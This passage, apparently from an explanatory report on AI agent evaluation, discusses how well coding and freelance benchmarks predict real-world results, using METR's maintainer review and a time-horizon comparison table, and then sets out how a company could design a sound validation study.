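A maintainer who rejects a patch usually explains what is wrong, and an agent given that explanation may be able to fix the patch within minutes. Most benchmarks leave out this feedback. METR expects that better instructions could also solve many of the style problems. The acceptance rate for first attempts is therefore probably lower than the share of issues that an agent and a maintainer could resolve together. To find out whether working together saves time, researchers would have to measure how long both spend on the finished patch, as METR suggests.

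Overly strict unit tests, which OpenAI found in coding benchmarks, can also make agents look worse than they are. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found an acceptable patch for only one of the 27 issues. This is reassuring, but with so few issues, the true share with an acceptable patch could be as high as about 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random.

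### Which rankings carry over

A test can overstate every agent's success and still put the agents in the right order. METR's maintainer study allows a rough check, because METR also calculated each model's 50% time horizon from both sets of results:

| Model | Horizon by unit tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
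| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures. GPT-5 came second by unit tests but tied for last by maintainers' decisions, partly because its code quality was worse. A company relying on the unit tests would have identified the best model but might have chosen wrongly between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These time horizons are much less certain than METR's usual ones because most of the benchmark's issues take people similar amounts of time.

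The Epoch Capabilities Index matches the freelance results more closely than *ShellBench* does. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied on the index at 169, and both later scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's results. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. On *ShellBench*, however, GPT-6 Astra was more than 15 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

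Three models are too few to establish that the index predicts performance on freelance work in general. An average over many benchmarks plausibly predicts results on a varied set of projects better than a single benchmark does, since the projects also require many skills. The same average was less useful for Epoch's narrower set of tasks.

### What a sound validation study would need

To validate a test, a company has to record the test's prediction before deployment and then compare it with results in use. Suppose the hotel company tests its agent on 200 requests picked at random from the past year, and the agent gets 190 right, or 95%. After launch, staff check the bookings behind 400 randomly chosen live requests and find 352 correct, or 88%. The gap is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11, so the test overestimated the agent's accuracy in use.

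The company can then compare success rates for each type of request. If the agent does as well on live refunds and room changes as it did in the test, the overall gap comes from a different mix of requests. If it does worse within each type, the company should check how guests word their requests, whether the tools behave differently and whether the two sets of graders applied the same standard. This comparison requires the same model and harness in both measurements.

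Reviewers of the live work should apply the standard that matters to the company, without knowing whether an agent or an employee did the work. They should also review some work done by employees, as METR's maintainers did, because a 12% error rate for the agent is less concerning if employees make errors in 10% of cases. If employees normally correct the agent's work, the study should record the result before and after correction, and the time employees spend correcting it.

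Testing whether a benchmark ranks agents correctly requires several agents. With five, the correlation between test scores and results in use has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 15 it has to be above about 0.51. Companies usually deploy only the agent that did best in the test, so they rarely learn how the others would have performed. A company could find out by randomly assigning a small share of low-risk requests to agents with lower scores and having staff approve every change. It could repeat the comparison whenever it considers a major update.
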